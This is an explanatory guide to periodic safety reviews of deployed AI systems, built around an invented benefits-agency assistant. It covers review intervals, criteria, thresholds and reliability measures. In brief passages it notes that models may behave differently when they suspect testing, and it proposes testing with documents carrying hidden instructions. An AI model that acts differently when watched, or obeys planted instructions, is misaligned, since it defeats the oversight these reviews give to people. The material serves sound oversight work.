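# Quarterly safety reviews of deployed AI systems: what to check and how to judge whether users trust them appropriately

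## What a safety review of a deployed AI system is

A safety review of a deployed AI system is a scheduled judgement of whether the system is still safe as people use it. "Deployed" means that real people are using it, at work or at home. The "system" includes the AI model, the interface, the tools the model can call, the model's written instructions, and safeguards against harm, such as filters, access limits and warnings. The reviewers compare what they know about the system with criteria they wrote down beforehand. A quarterly review takes place every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

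Either the developer, which builds the model, or the deployer, which puts it to use, can hold a safety review. An AI company that runs its own chatbot is both, while a hospital or a bank usually deploys a model that somebody else built.

The following example, including its figures, is invented. A public agency that pays housing, disability and child benefits gives its 2,000 caseworkers an AI assistant for questions about the rules. A caseworker might ask whether a student with a part-time job can get housing support. The assistant searches the agency's rulebook and replies in a few sentences, with a link to the relevant passage. The agency buys access to the model from a developer, but it wrote the assistant's instructions and connected the rulebook search itself. The assistant cannot open case files or approve payments, so caseworkers still decide every claim. They hold 120,000 conversations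 with it in a quarter, an average of 60 each, or about one per working day. A wrong answer can cost a family its rent money or leave it with an overpayment to pay back.

### Monitoring, audits and incident response

A review relies on monitoring, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial operation. Quality management distinguishes monitoring from review. In the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, monitoring means determining the status of something, generally at different times, as quoted in *Monitoring*, a glossary page of the EU's railway agency, ERA. A review, according to ERA's *Review*, determines whether the thing is suitable, adequate or effective for reaching its objectives. (A new edition, ISO's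 *Quality management* (2026), has since modified some of the definitions.) If monitoring shows that 7 percent of the assistant's answers were wrong, reviewers must decide whether that rate is tolerable and what the agency will do if it isn't.

Unlike a review, an audit must be independent. Under the 2015 definition in ERA's *Audit*, the people who gather and weigh the evidence must not be responsible for the thing they examine, though they may work for the same organisation. The team that runs the benefits assistant can review it, and probably knows best where to look, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Laws in the United States are starting to require outside audits, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the statutes so far. Illinois will require yearly third-party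 audits from 2028, but only of large developers of the most advanced models, and only for catastrophic risks. That law does not cover a benefits agency with a rulebook assistant, and the agency's own review may be the only regular check on the assistant.

Incident response begins when something goes wrong. People have to contain the problem, find the cause and tell whoever must know, and a quarterly schedule is far too slow for this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines for reporting a serious incident under the EU's AI Act: 15 days in general, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Quarterly reviewers later use the incident log as one of their sources. They can check whether incidents have become more frequent since the last quarter and whether the repairs held,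 which the responders had no time to do.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers and deployers also test systems before launch, which catches many failures while they are still easy to fix. But these tests cover the failures that testers thought of, under conditions they controlled. Once in use, systems meet other conditions and fail in other ways.

One reason is that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the system usually draws from those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer on another run. Suppose the assistant gives a seriously wrong answer once in 500 times. A tester who asks it 300 questions, once each, has a 55 percent chance of seeing no such error (0.998 to the 300th power). At the same rate, with one answer per conversation, the quarter's 120,000 conversations would contain about 240 such errors.

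Users also bring tasks that nobody foresaw. The agency tested the assistant on questions about rules, but within weeks some caseworkers may be using it to draft letters to claimants, or pasting in doctors' notes and asking whether the claimant counts as disabled. Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue in *Safe beyond sale* that many uses cannot be anticipated, and that a system's performance may change in a new context or when someone connects it to a tool such as a web browser. Hostile users add to the problem. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every prompt an attacker could write.

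The system itself also changes when the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the agency rewords its instructions, or someone adds a tool. After each change, the old test results describe a system that is no longer in use. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version, components, users and purpose that the evaluators examined. They would require a fresh assessment when the version changes and would not automatically apply the finding to another workplace. That standard is strict, and an agency that reran every test after every reworded instruction would have little time for other work. A scheduled review is partly a compromise, because it catches the accumulated effect of changes that seemed too small to test one by one.

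Finally, recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they behave in ordinary use.

### Who holds the evidence

The evidence for a review is in several places. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between upstream and downstream information. The developer holds the upstream information, which covers how it built the model, which safeguards it applied and how earlier tests went. The organisations that deploy the system hold the downstream information about what happens in use.

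The developer of the benefits assistant and the agency using it tend to notice different problems. If a new model version has begun to invent legal citations, the developer may see it in thousands of conversations across its many customers, while the agency would see two or three and take them for flukes. But the developer does not learn what became of an answer, whereas the agency knows whether a supervisor corrected the decision, whether the claimant complained, and who won the appeal. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that such records may reveal failures that the developer's own evaluations did not anticipate. The EU's AI Act relies on this knowledge when it requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep the logs under their control and notify the provider of serious incidents.

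The two do not share information automatically. Logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite. Dependence on a supplier can make audits harder too. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data when asked, which impeded later audits. A deployer that wants to hold reviews should settle its access to logs and version histories in the contract, before it needs to investigate anything.

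Some evidence reaches neither the agency nor the developer. If a caseworker puts a claimant's question to a chatbot on a private phone, the exchange does not appear in the agency's logs or in the developer's records of the agency's traffic. Automated monitoring also misses problems inside the system. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3 percent of the cases. The figure does not apply to wrong benefit decisions, which are a different kind of fault, but it is a good reason to ask caseworkers what they have noticed as well as reviewing a dashboard.

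### How settled the methods are

Agencies have no accepted method for doing all this. The best evidence is NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report in which Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and a common terminology are all "nascent".

Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in April 2025 by drafting monitoring categories from 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models. The center then held three online workshops in April and May. The first two had 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 participants. NIST gives the total as more than 250, although these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, while the reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. The work produced six monitoring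 categories and a long list of unsolved problems.

The participants disagreed about, or did not know, basic things like what to monitor, how often to do it, and whose job it is. One asked how monitoring differs from an audit. Others lacked reliable sets of correct answers to check a system's output against.

This evidence is testimony from participants, many of whom NIST invited, and NIST worked from notes rather than recordings. The number of people who mentioned a problem doesn't measure how much harm it does, and the material is well over a year old. Testimony is still the right kind of evidence for the narrow claim that no agreed method exists, because if practitioners had a standard they trusted, a few of those 200 people would presumably have named it. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the neighbouring field of incident reporting in 2026 and also found no standardised requirements for monitoring.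 The agency therefore needs to define its own terms before the first review. Otherwise, reviewers will count an outdated link as an error one quarter but not the next, and the two error rates won't be comparable.

### One review from start to finish

A safety review is based on ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual stages: an organisation sets the scope and criteria, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe it would be, evaluates the result against the criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. A review repeats the later stages with evidence from real use instead of forecasts.

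Before launch, the benefits agency wrote down several criteria. Under one of them, no more than 3 percent of answers about eligibility may contain a mistake that would change what a claimant receives. If more do, the agency withdraws the affected topic until it has fixed the cause. A usable criterion has a measure (the share of answers with such a mistake), a population (answers about eligibility), a threshold (3 percent) and an action (withdrawing the topic).

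**Gathering evidence.** At the end of the quarter, the reviewers randomly select 400 answers from conversations about eligibility, and benefits specialists check each one against the current rules. The reviewers also collect complaints, successful appeals and the incident log. They list every change to the instructions and the rulebook search, and the developer tells them which model version ran on which dates.

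The specialists find 28 wrong answers in 400, or 7 percent. The reviewers compare that count with the threshold, which allows 12, and with the baseline, the earlier value, which was 10.

If the true error rate were 3 percent, fewer than one sample in 10,000 would contain 28 or more errors, so the reviewers rule out chance and look for a cause. They find that 19 of the 28 wrong answers concern a housing supplement whose rules changed in the second month. The rulebook search still returned the old text. The other nine errors are 2.25 percent of the sample, which is within the threshold. Nobody had changed the model, and a rerun of the release test would have shown no problem because the test's answer key was also out of date.

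The reviewers still do not know how much harm the errors did. They cannot tell from the transcripts whether caseworkers trusted the answers, which is an attitude, or whether they relied on them, which is a behaviour. Someone has to check reliance by reading the case files to see how the caseworkers decided.

**Acting.** As the criterion requires, the agency first switches off answers about the housing supplement the same day and sends those questions to a specialist desk. It then loads the new rules, corrects the answer key, tests again, and reopens the supplement claims that caseworkers have decided since the rules changed.

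**Recording.** The reviewers record the versions of the model, the instructions and the rulebook, how they drew the sample, what they found, who made the decision, and when someone will check whether the repair worked. Kalkar and colleagues want outside verifiers to report separately what passed, what failed and what they could not assess for lack of information, and internal reviewers should do the same. At the benefits agency, the list of what they could not assess would include the claimants who received too little and never appealed.

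## How often to review, and what should force an earlier review

The housing rules changed in the second month of the benefits agency's quarter. By the time the reviewers drew their sample, caseworkers had been getting the old text for one to two months. A monthly review would have caught the fault sooner, and a yearly one might have left it in place for most of a year.

No research has established the right interval between reviews. Rao and colleagues list it as an open question, along with whether the calendar or events should set the date, and one participant in their workshops asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. The case for a quarterly review therefore rests on argument. Reviews should not be far apart, because a fault that sets off no alarm keeps running until somebody looks for it. They should not be too close together either, because a good review takes skilled people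 weeks. The agency needs a fixed date because some changes are so gradual that no single event would prompt anyone to look. These reasons could also support an interval of two or five months, but three is more practical because most organisations already plan and report by the quarter.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Let T be the interval between reviews and L the reporting lag, which is the time from the end of the period under review until the reviewers deliver their findings. If a fault is equally likely to start at any moment in the interval, it runs for T/2 on average before the period ends, and for T at most. The reviewers report it L later, so the delay from the start of a fault to the report averages T/2 + L and is at most T + L.

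The benefits assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month. With a lag of one month, the delays look like this:

| Interval (T) | Average delay | Longest delay | Conversations during an average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months | 60,000 |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months | 100,000 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 160,000 |
| 12 months | 7 months | 13 months | 280,000 |

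Moving from quarterly to monthly reviews shortens the average delay by one month but triples the number of reviews. Cutting the lag from a month to two weeks shortens the delay by half a month and adds no reviews. Each week cut from the lag shortens the average delay by a full week, while each week cut from the interval between reviews shortens it by only half a week. An agency that wants faster answers should probably shorten the lag first.

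Many faults arrive with a change to the system, so the calculation makes the reviews look better than they are by assuming that faults start at random moments. If the developer releases a new model the day after the period closes, any fault in it goes unreviewed for the full four months.

The formula also assumes that the first review after a fault begins will find it. If each review finds it with probability p, independently of the others, then an average of (1 − p)/p reviews miss it before one finds it, and each miss adds another T to the delay. The average delay becomes T/2 + L + T(1 − p)/p. Suppose a hurried quarterly review catches a certain fault half the time, and a thorough half-yearly one catches it nine times in ten. The average delay is then 5.5 months with quarterly reviews and about 4.7 months with half-yearly ones. These probabilities are invented, but they show that frequent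 reviews are only worth having if they remain thorough.

### Which faults cannot wait

The agency can write down how long each fault on its list of possible faults may run before the harm becomes unacceptable. If that is less than four months, a quarterly review cannot be the only way of finding the fault. For example, nobody would accept four months of the model answering from memory because the rulebook search had broken down, or four months without a working filter for personal data. Such faults need a continuous alarm, which is software that measures something all the time and notifies a person when the figure crosses a limit.

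Alarms work only for things a program can count, and somebody has to respond when one goes off. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear what to do once a monitor detected an anomaly. The same report cites a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale. A few alarms, each with a named person and a prepared response, will do more good than a large number of alarms.

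Wrong answers about eligibility do harm quickly, but only a benefits specialist can recognise them. The agency can catch them sooner by spreading the specialists' checks over the quarter. The specialists checked 400 answers at the end of the quarter, which comes to about 31 a week. Of the 28 errors they found, 19 concerned the housing supplement, and all of those arose in the last one or two months. If the specialists had checked 31 answers each week, they would have seen two to four housing errors a week from the time the rules changed. They could have alerted the agency within a week or two, for the same amount of work.

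The quarterly review then covers the slow problems that take judgement. Caseworkers may gradually stop opening the linked passage, or increasingly use the assistant for letters to claimants. Such changes don't happen on a particular day, so a delay of a few months does less harm.

### Whether the pace of AI calls for shorter intervals

AI models are improving so fast that even a quarter can seem a long time between reviews. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluator METR, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in a quarter, 3.2 in half a year and 10 in a year.

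The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size would put the quarterly factor between 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons are less reliable, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

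It is less clear how much the trend reveals about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated task horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

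METR's trend is a better argument for reviewing the benefits assistant at each new version than for reviewing it every month. The assistant stays the same until the developer replaces the model, and then it may change a great deal in one day. Even if the trend held everywhere, the assistant would not gradually become 1.8 times as capable over a quarter.

The pace of AI progress counts against long intervals between reviews, for two reasons. Attackers and claimants get better tools even if the agency doesn't change its own. Criteria also go out of date. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. After a year without a review, the agency could be judging a new model by criteria it wrote for a model with a tenth of the time horizon.

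### Intervals that laws and companies have set

California's SB 53, in force from 1 January 2026 (The National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), sets a narrow three-month reporting schedule. Every three months, a large developer of frontier models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of those models, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule to the office in writing (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*).

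Read literally, the clause requires summaries of assessments, not a new assessment each quarter. It covers only the developer's in-house use of its models, so it excludes a public chatbot's effect on its users. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also high. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, the term means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Beyond the three-month interval, SB 53 therefore offers little precedent for a quarterly review of a deployed system.

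The law sets different schedules for its other requirements. According to Mayer Brown, large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act does not require quarterly reviews. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written monitoring plan. Deployers must also monitor these systems, but the Act sets no interval for either duty. Companies that sign the 2025 code of practice, which spells out the Act's safety duties for general-purpose models, are expected to update the reports on their most capable models at least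 every six months, with exceptions, for example when a model has not changed.

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that required evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance in a test. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work.

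The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The new rule could also be triggered at any time by a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

This is a company's own account of why it relaxed its rule, and three days is weak evidence that a quarter is too short. But the worry about rushed work is reasonable, and some evidence takes longer than a quarter to gather. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said that studies of biological risk, including a laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies were finished.

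The benefits agency's task is much lighter. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to check an answer, 400 answers take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. The agency can do that every quarter, though perhaps not every month.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, lets each report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add last-minute changes. The company used all 30 days for its second report, which was published on 14 August and covered the situation up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

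The policy allows T to be up to six months and L up to one, so a fault could take seven months to appear in a scheduled report. Anthropic's staff may know about it much earlier. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems long. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about a fifth in that month. Outside scrutiny takes even longer. METR (2026) published its review of one section of the February report on 8 May.

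Anthropic's other publications follow different schedules. It publishes figures on reports of child sexual abuse material by half-year, while its September 2026 report on misuse (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026. Risk Reports were unusual when they began. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way.

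### Events that should bring a review forward

A new model version is the clearest reason to review early. The agency should rerun its release tests before caseworkers get the new version, and have specialists check a sample of real answers in the first weeks. Anthropic has a comparable rule: outside its regular schedule, it publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. When it judges that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, its deadline for the analysis is 30 days later.

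A new tool or a new group of users can matter as much as a change to the model. If the agency let the assistant open case files, a wrong answer could expose private data. If it gave claimants access to the assistant, the answers would reach people who haven't been trained to doubt them.

Once responders have contained a serious incident, reviewers carry out an early review to look for the same weakness elsewhere and decide whether the system can stay in use meanwhile. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI quarantined an internal research model after an incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it validated its safeguards. An incident at another organisation that uses the same model should also prompt a check.

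The agency should also act when a measurement crosses a threshold between reviews, as the weekly housing errors might have done. It has to decide beforehand how many bad answers should trigger action, because a small weekly sample will sometimes look alarming by chance.

The housing fault suggests that, for this kind of system, a change in the benefit rules should also trigger a review. No model, tool or user group had changed. Somebody at the agency knew the date of the new rules well in advance and could have scheduled a check of the rulebook search for the morning they took effect.

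With so many triggers, the agency could end up reviewing all the time. It can avoid this by limiting each early review to the criteria the event could affect. For example, a new housing rule calls for a check of only the housing answers. The triggers should also be plain facts, such as a new version number or a new tool. If the trigger is a "significant change", the team that wants to launch the change will usually decide whether it is significant.

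An early review should not postpone the next scheduled one. If every early review restarted the three-month interval, an agency that updates its assistant often might never complete a full review, and would then miss gradual changes in how caseworkers use the assistant.

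## Which criteria to check and what counts as failing one

Every review, early or scheduled, compares the system with its criteria, so the criteria need to be specific. Before launch, the benefits agency set a limit of 3 percent wrong answers. When the specialists found 28 wrong answers in 400, or 7 percent, reviewers could see that the assistant had exceeded the limit. If the criterion had been only "the assistant is accurate", one reviewer could have passed it because 93 percent is accurate enough for a reference tool, and another could have failed it because no mistake about a family's rent is acceptable.

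### The parts of a criterion

The agency's criterion had a measure, a population, a threshold and an action. It also needs a data source and an owner. With all six parts, "the assistant is accurate" becomes:

No more than 3 percent of answers about eligibility may contain a mistake that would change what a claimant receives. Each quarter, benefits specialists check a random sample of 400 answers against the rules in force on the day each answer was given. If more than 3 percent of the sample contain such a mistake, the head of benefits policy withdraws the affected topics the same day.

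The error rate depends on the data source. If the agency had counted complaints instead of drawing a sample, it would probably have found only a handful of errors, since a caseworker who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Without the words "on the day of each answer", the specialists might mark correct answers from the first month as wrong because the housing rules changed in the second.

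The owner is the person who has to act, and should not also grade the answers. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) answer this with a matrix of each person's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life. They tried their process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts, which gives early evidence that reviewers can use the scheme to find problems. Nobody has shown that naming an owner makes a system safer, but withdrawing a topic will annoy 2,000 caseworkers, and if it is nobody's job, every manager can wait for another to do it.

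Sometimes a criterion has no result because logs are missing or the specialists ran out of time. The agency should decide beforehand how to handle these cases, because otherwise the easiest way to pass a difficult criterion is to leave it unmeasured. One reasonable rule is that the owner must repair the data source by a fixed date, and that a second quarter without a result counts as a failure.

### NIST's six categories

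An agency that writes criteria from memory will cover the problems it has already had. The six categories in the NIST report help it notice others. The table gives one sample criterion for each category. The agency and the numbers are invented.

| Category | What to measure | Sample criterion and data source | Owner, and action on failure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | No more than 3% of eligibility answers contain a mistake that would change a payment; random sample of 400 | Head of benefits policy withdraws the topic | Establishing the right answer |
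| Operations | Whether the service stays up, and what it costs | At least 99.5% of rulebook searches finish without an error; server logs | IT manager adds a backup search within a month | Logs lie scattered over several systems |
| Human factors | How people use and understand the system | At least 36 of 40 caseworkers, picked at random, can find the rule behind an answer in two minutes; observed sessions | Training manager redesigns the links and repeats the sessions | Logs contain what users typed, not what they understood |
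| Security | Weakness against attacks and misuse | None of 200 test documents with hidden instructions changes an eligibility answer; new documents each quarter | Security officer blocks pasted documents | A model may behave differently under test |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and terms of use | No claimant's medical details remain in the logs after 30 days; automated scan of all logs | Data protection officer deletes them and finds the cause | Rules change and differ from place to place |
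| Large-scale impacts | Effects on whole groups of people | In no claimant group do successful appeals per 1,000 decisions rise more than 10% above the year before launch; appeal records | Deputy director orders a check of that group's case files | Harm may be invisible in any single case |

Published tests can contain many wrong answers, even when the rules that determine the right ones are written down. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a well-known set of 50 airline customer-service tasks and had to drop 24 of them because other researchers had found errors such as faulty answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The agency should have two specialists answer each test question separately before it marks the assistant's answer wrong.

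Human factors are the least developed category. They made up a larger share of the discussion in NIST's workshops than of the research literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that the subject is underexplored. Pop-up surveys work badly here. One participant warned that most people will ignore them and only unhappy users will answer, so the sample criterion has someone sit beside 40 caseworkers and watch them instead.

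For large-scale impacts, the report defines the aim as "human flourishing", which no benefits agency can measure. Appeals are an imperfect substitute. If the assistant's answers led caseworkers to award slightly too little to thousands of people, few would notice and fewer would appeal. A falling appeal rate could also mean that claimants have given up. The sample criterion will catch a large harm to one group but probably miss a small harm to everyone.

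The Australian government's technical standard for AI includes many of the same criteria. Its *Statement 38* gives agencies twelve criteria for testing and monitoring a system in use, including performance and drift, infrastructure, collaboration between people and machines, security and compliance. Costs and transparency are separate criteria, while NIST treats them as parts of a broader category. The security criterion is more concrete than anything in NIST's list. For example, an agency must ensure that its supplier does not use the agency's data to improve the supplier's own products. The Australian list replaces large-scale impacts with "unintended consequences". To find these, agencies should trace how people use the outputs, search for recurring harms, and check whether some groups are not using the system at all.

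The Australian criteria, however, are duties to monitor something, not criteria as this reference uses the term. One requires "pre-defined metrics" for performance, but none sets a threshold, and the one on compliance is a single sentence. An agency could carry out all twelve and still not know whether its assistant had passed. Leaving thresholds to the agency is sensible in a standard for every kind of system, but an agency that adopts the standard still has to set them.

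### Changes, complaints and old findings

Categories describe a system at the time of the review. Reviewers also need to look at what has happened since the previous review. Three further checks cover most of this.

Reviewers should start with the list of changes, which for the benefits assistant includes changes in the benefit rules. The criterion can require every change to have a date, the name of the person who approved it, and a note of which criteria it could affect. An unrecorded change is a failure even if it did no harm, because the reviewers can no longer tell which version of the system they measured.

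The reviewers then go through incidents and complaints. A criterion based on how the agency handles them is better than a limit on their number, which would reward the agency for making it difficult to complain. For example, the criterion could require staff to trace every complaint about a wrong payment to the conversation behind it, if there was one, within ten working days. *Statement 38* suggests several channels for complaints and asks agencies to consider anonymous ones, which would suit a caseworker who followed a wrong answer and is reluctant to admit it.

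Complaints cannot replace the sample. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), a framework mostly by Google staff, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues say that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor AI in health. The problem is worse at the benefits agency because claimants never see the assistant. Someone who is paid too little may complain about the caseworker, or not complain at all.

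Finally, the reviewers check whether the agency fixed the problems the last review found, because this decides whether reviews have any effect. Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits are implicitly meant to hold organisations accountable but rarely do. Each finding should therefore stay open until someone other than the person who made the repair has tested it. For the housing supplement, a specialist who had no part in the repair would ask the assistant new questions. If a finding is still open after two reviews, it should go to the head of the agency.

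### Averages and worst cases

An error rate of 7 percent across the whole sample can include a much higher rate on one topic. Suppose 40 of the 400 answers concerned the housing supplement, and 19 of those 40 were wrong. In a quarter with fewer housing questions, the same fault could have left the overall rate under 3 percent. The agency should therefore add an error-rate limit for each large topic.

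An average can also hide answers that vary from one try to the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 136 small tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task had four versions that required the same skill. The researchers ran each of the resulting 544 prompts six times on each of 18 models. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers also used the six runs to calculate how often a model would answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent.

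The gap between models widened when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on all 16. Arithmetic explains most of this. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on single tries, so if its errors were random, it would get all 16 right only 70 percent of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). The actual figure was 92 percent, because its errors were mostly on the same few prompts.

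Those two kinds of error need different tests. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. A single run will find the prompts a model always fails, but it takes repeated runs to reliably find those it fails only sometimes. Wording also matters. When one of the 12 best models failed a task, it usually failed only one of the task's four versions, so a tester who tried just one version would probably have missed the failure.

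The 86 percent figure doesn't apply to the benefits assistant. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, so these are known weak spots rather than a sample of everyday questions. More than half the prompts included an image, and misread images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. On text-only tasks, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strict measure. People were right 91 percent of the time on a single try at one version of each task, but they weren't asked to answer all four versions four times, so it isn't clear how they would do on that test.

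The agency can apply the same method to the 50 eligibility questions that caseworkers ask most often. It can write each question in four ways, put each version to the assistant four times, and use a program to compare the 800 answers with an agreed key. A criterion might require the assistant to get all 16 answers right for at least 45 of the 50 questions, and specialists to write a fixed answer for any question that fails. This protects families in the same position from getting different decisions because their caseworkers phrased the question differently.

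Rabanser and colleagues offer a measure of only consistency. A system that succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs scores (2p − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. Since a system that is always wrong also scores 1, the agency would have to report this score alongside the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that reliability, which combines consistency with two other qualities, had improved far less than accuracy.

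They leave safety out of that combined score and treat it as a hard constraint, because a system that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still have an excellent average. The agency should do the same with its worst errors. An answer that understates a payment by a few pounds and one that wrongly denies emergency housing to a family about to lose its home each count as one mistake in the sample of 400. The second kind of error needs its own criterion, with a threshold of zero confirmed cases from any source, since a rare error may never turn up in a sample. Good performance elsewhere should not offset a failure on this criterion, which is also a reason not to combine all the criteria into a single score.

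### Where thresholds come from

An agency can set a limit like the 3 percent one by choosing a fixed number, by comparing the system with its own past performance, or by comparing it with people who work without it.

Absolute limits are normal in older safety fields. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such a limit is clear and stays the same when performance gets worse, but a percentage can look stricter than it is. If half of the 120,000 conversations in a quarter contain one answer about eligibility, an error limit of 3 percent permits 1,800 wrong answers that could change somebody's payment. If caseworkers use the assistant twice as much, the same limit permits 3,600. The agency should first estimate how many wrong payments it could find and correct in a quarter, then set the limit at the error rate that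 would produce that number.

The right limit also depends on what happens after the system answers. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want each health application to have thresholds that fit its clinical risk, not universal or arbitrary cutoffs. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the limit should become stricter as a system acts more independently. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful if somebody checks its work, but it is unacceptable if nobody does. If the agency let its assistant approve payments, it would have to replace the 3 percent limit with a much lower one.

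An absolute limit is also less precise when the people who apply it disagree. Two physicians who rate the same material commonly differ by 30 to 40 percent or more, according to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues. Benefit rules leave less room for judgement than medicine, so benefits specialists should agree more often. Still, if they disagree about one answer in ten, a 3 percent limit means little until they settle what counts as a mistake.

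With a baseline, reviewers don't have to decide what is acceptable in general. The agency's baseline error rate was 2.5 percent, and it can treat any clear rise as a warning. Participants in NIST's workshops asked for such "deviation thresholds", and Rao and colleagues list the lack of baselines and thresholds among the gaps in the field. Comparing each quarter only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If the error rate may rise by up to one percentage point each quarter, it could go from 2.5 to 6.5 percent in a year, and the assistant would pass every review. Also comparing each quarter with the rate at launch prevents this. A baseline doesn't show whether the system was good enough to begin with.

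Comparing the assistant with unaided people can be very misleading, although it seems the fairest comparison because the alternative to the assistant is a caseworker without one. In an experiment close to the invented agency's situation, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Those who worked without a chatbot got 49 percent right. The others saw suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had fixed in advance, and they scored 27 points higher when the suggestions were 96 to 100 percent accurate.

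A poor chatbot would pass this standard. One that was right 53 percent of the time would beat the unaided caseworkers, and even the group shown suggestions that were 53 to 73 percent accurate scored 8 points higher than people working alone. Yet on easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so the tool could leave a claimant with a simple case worse off.

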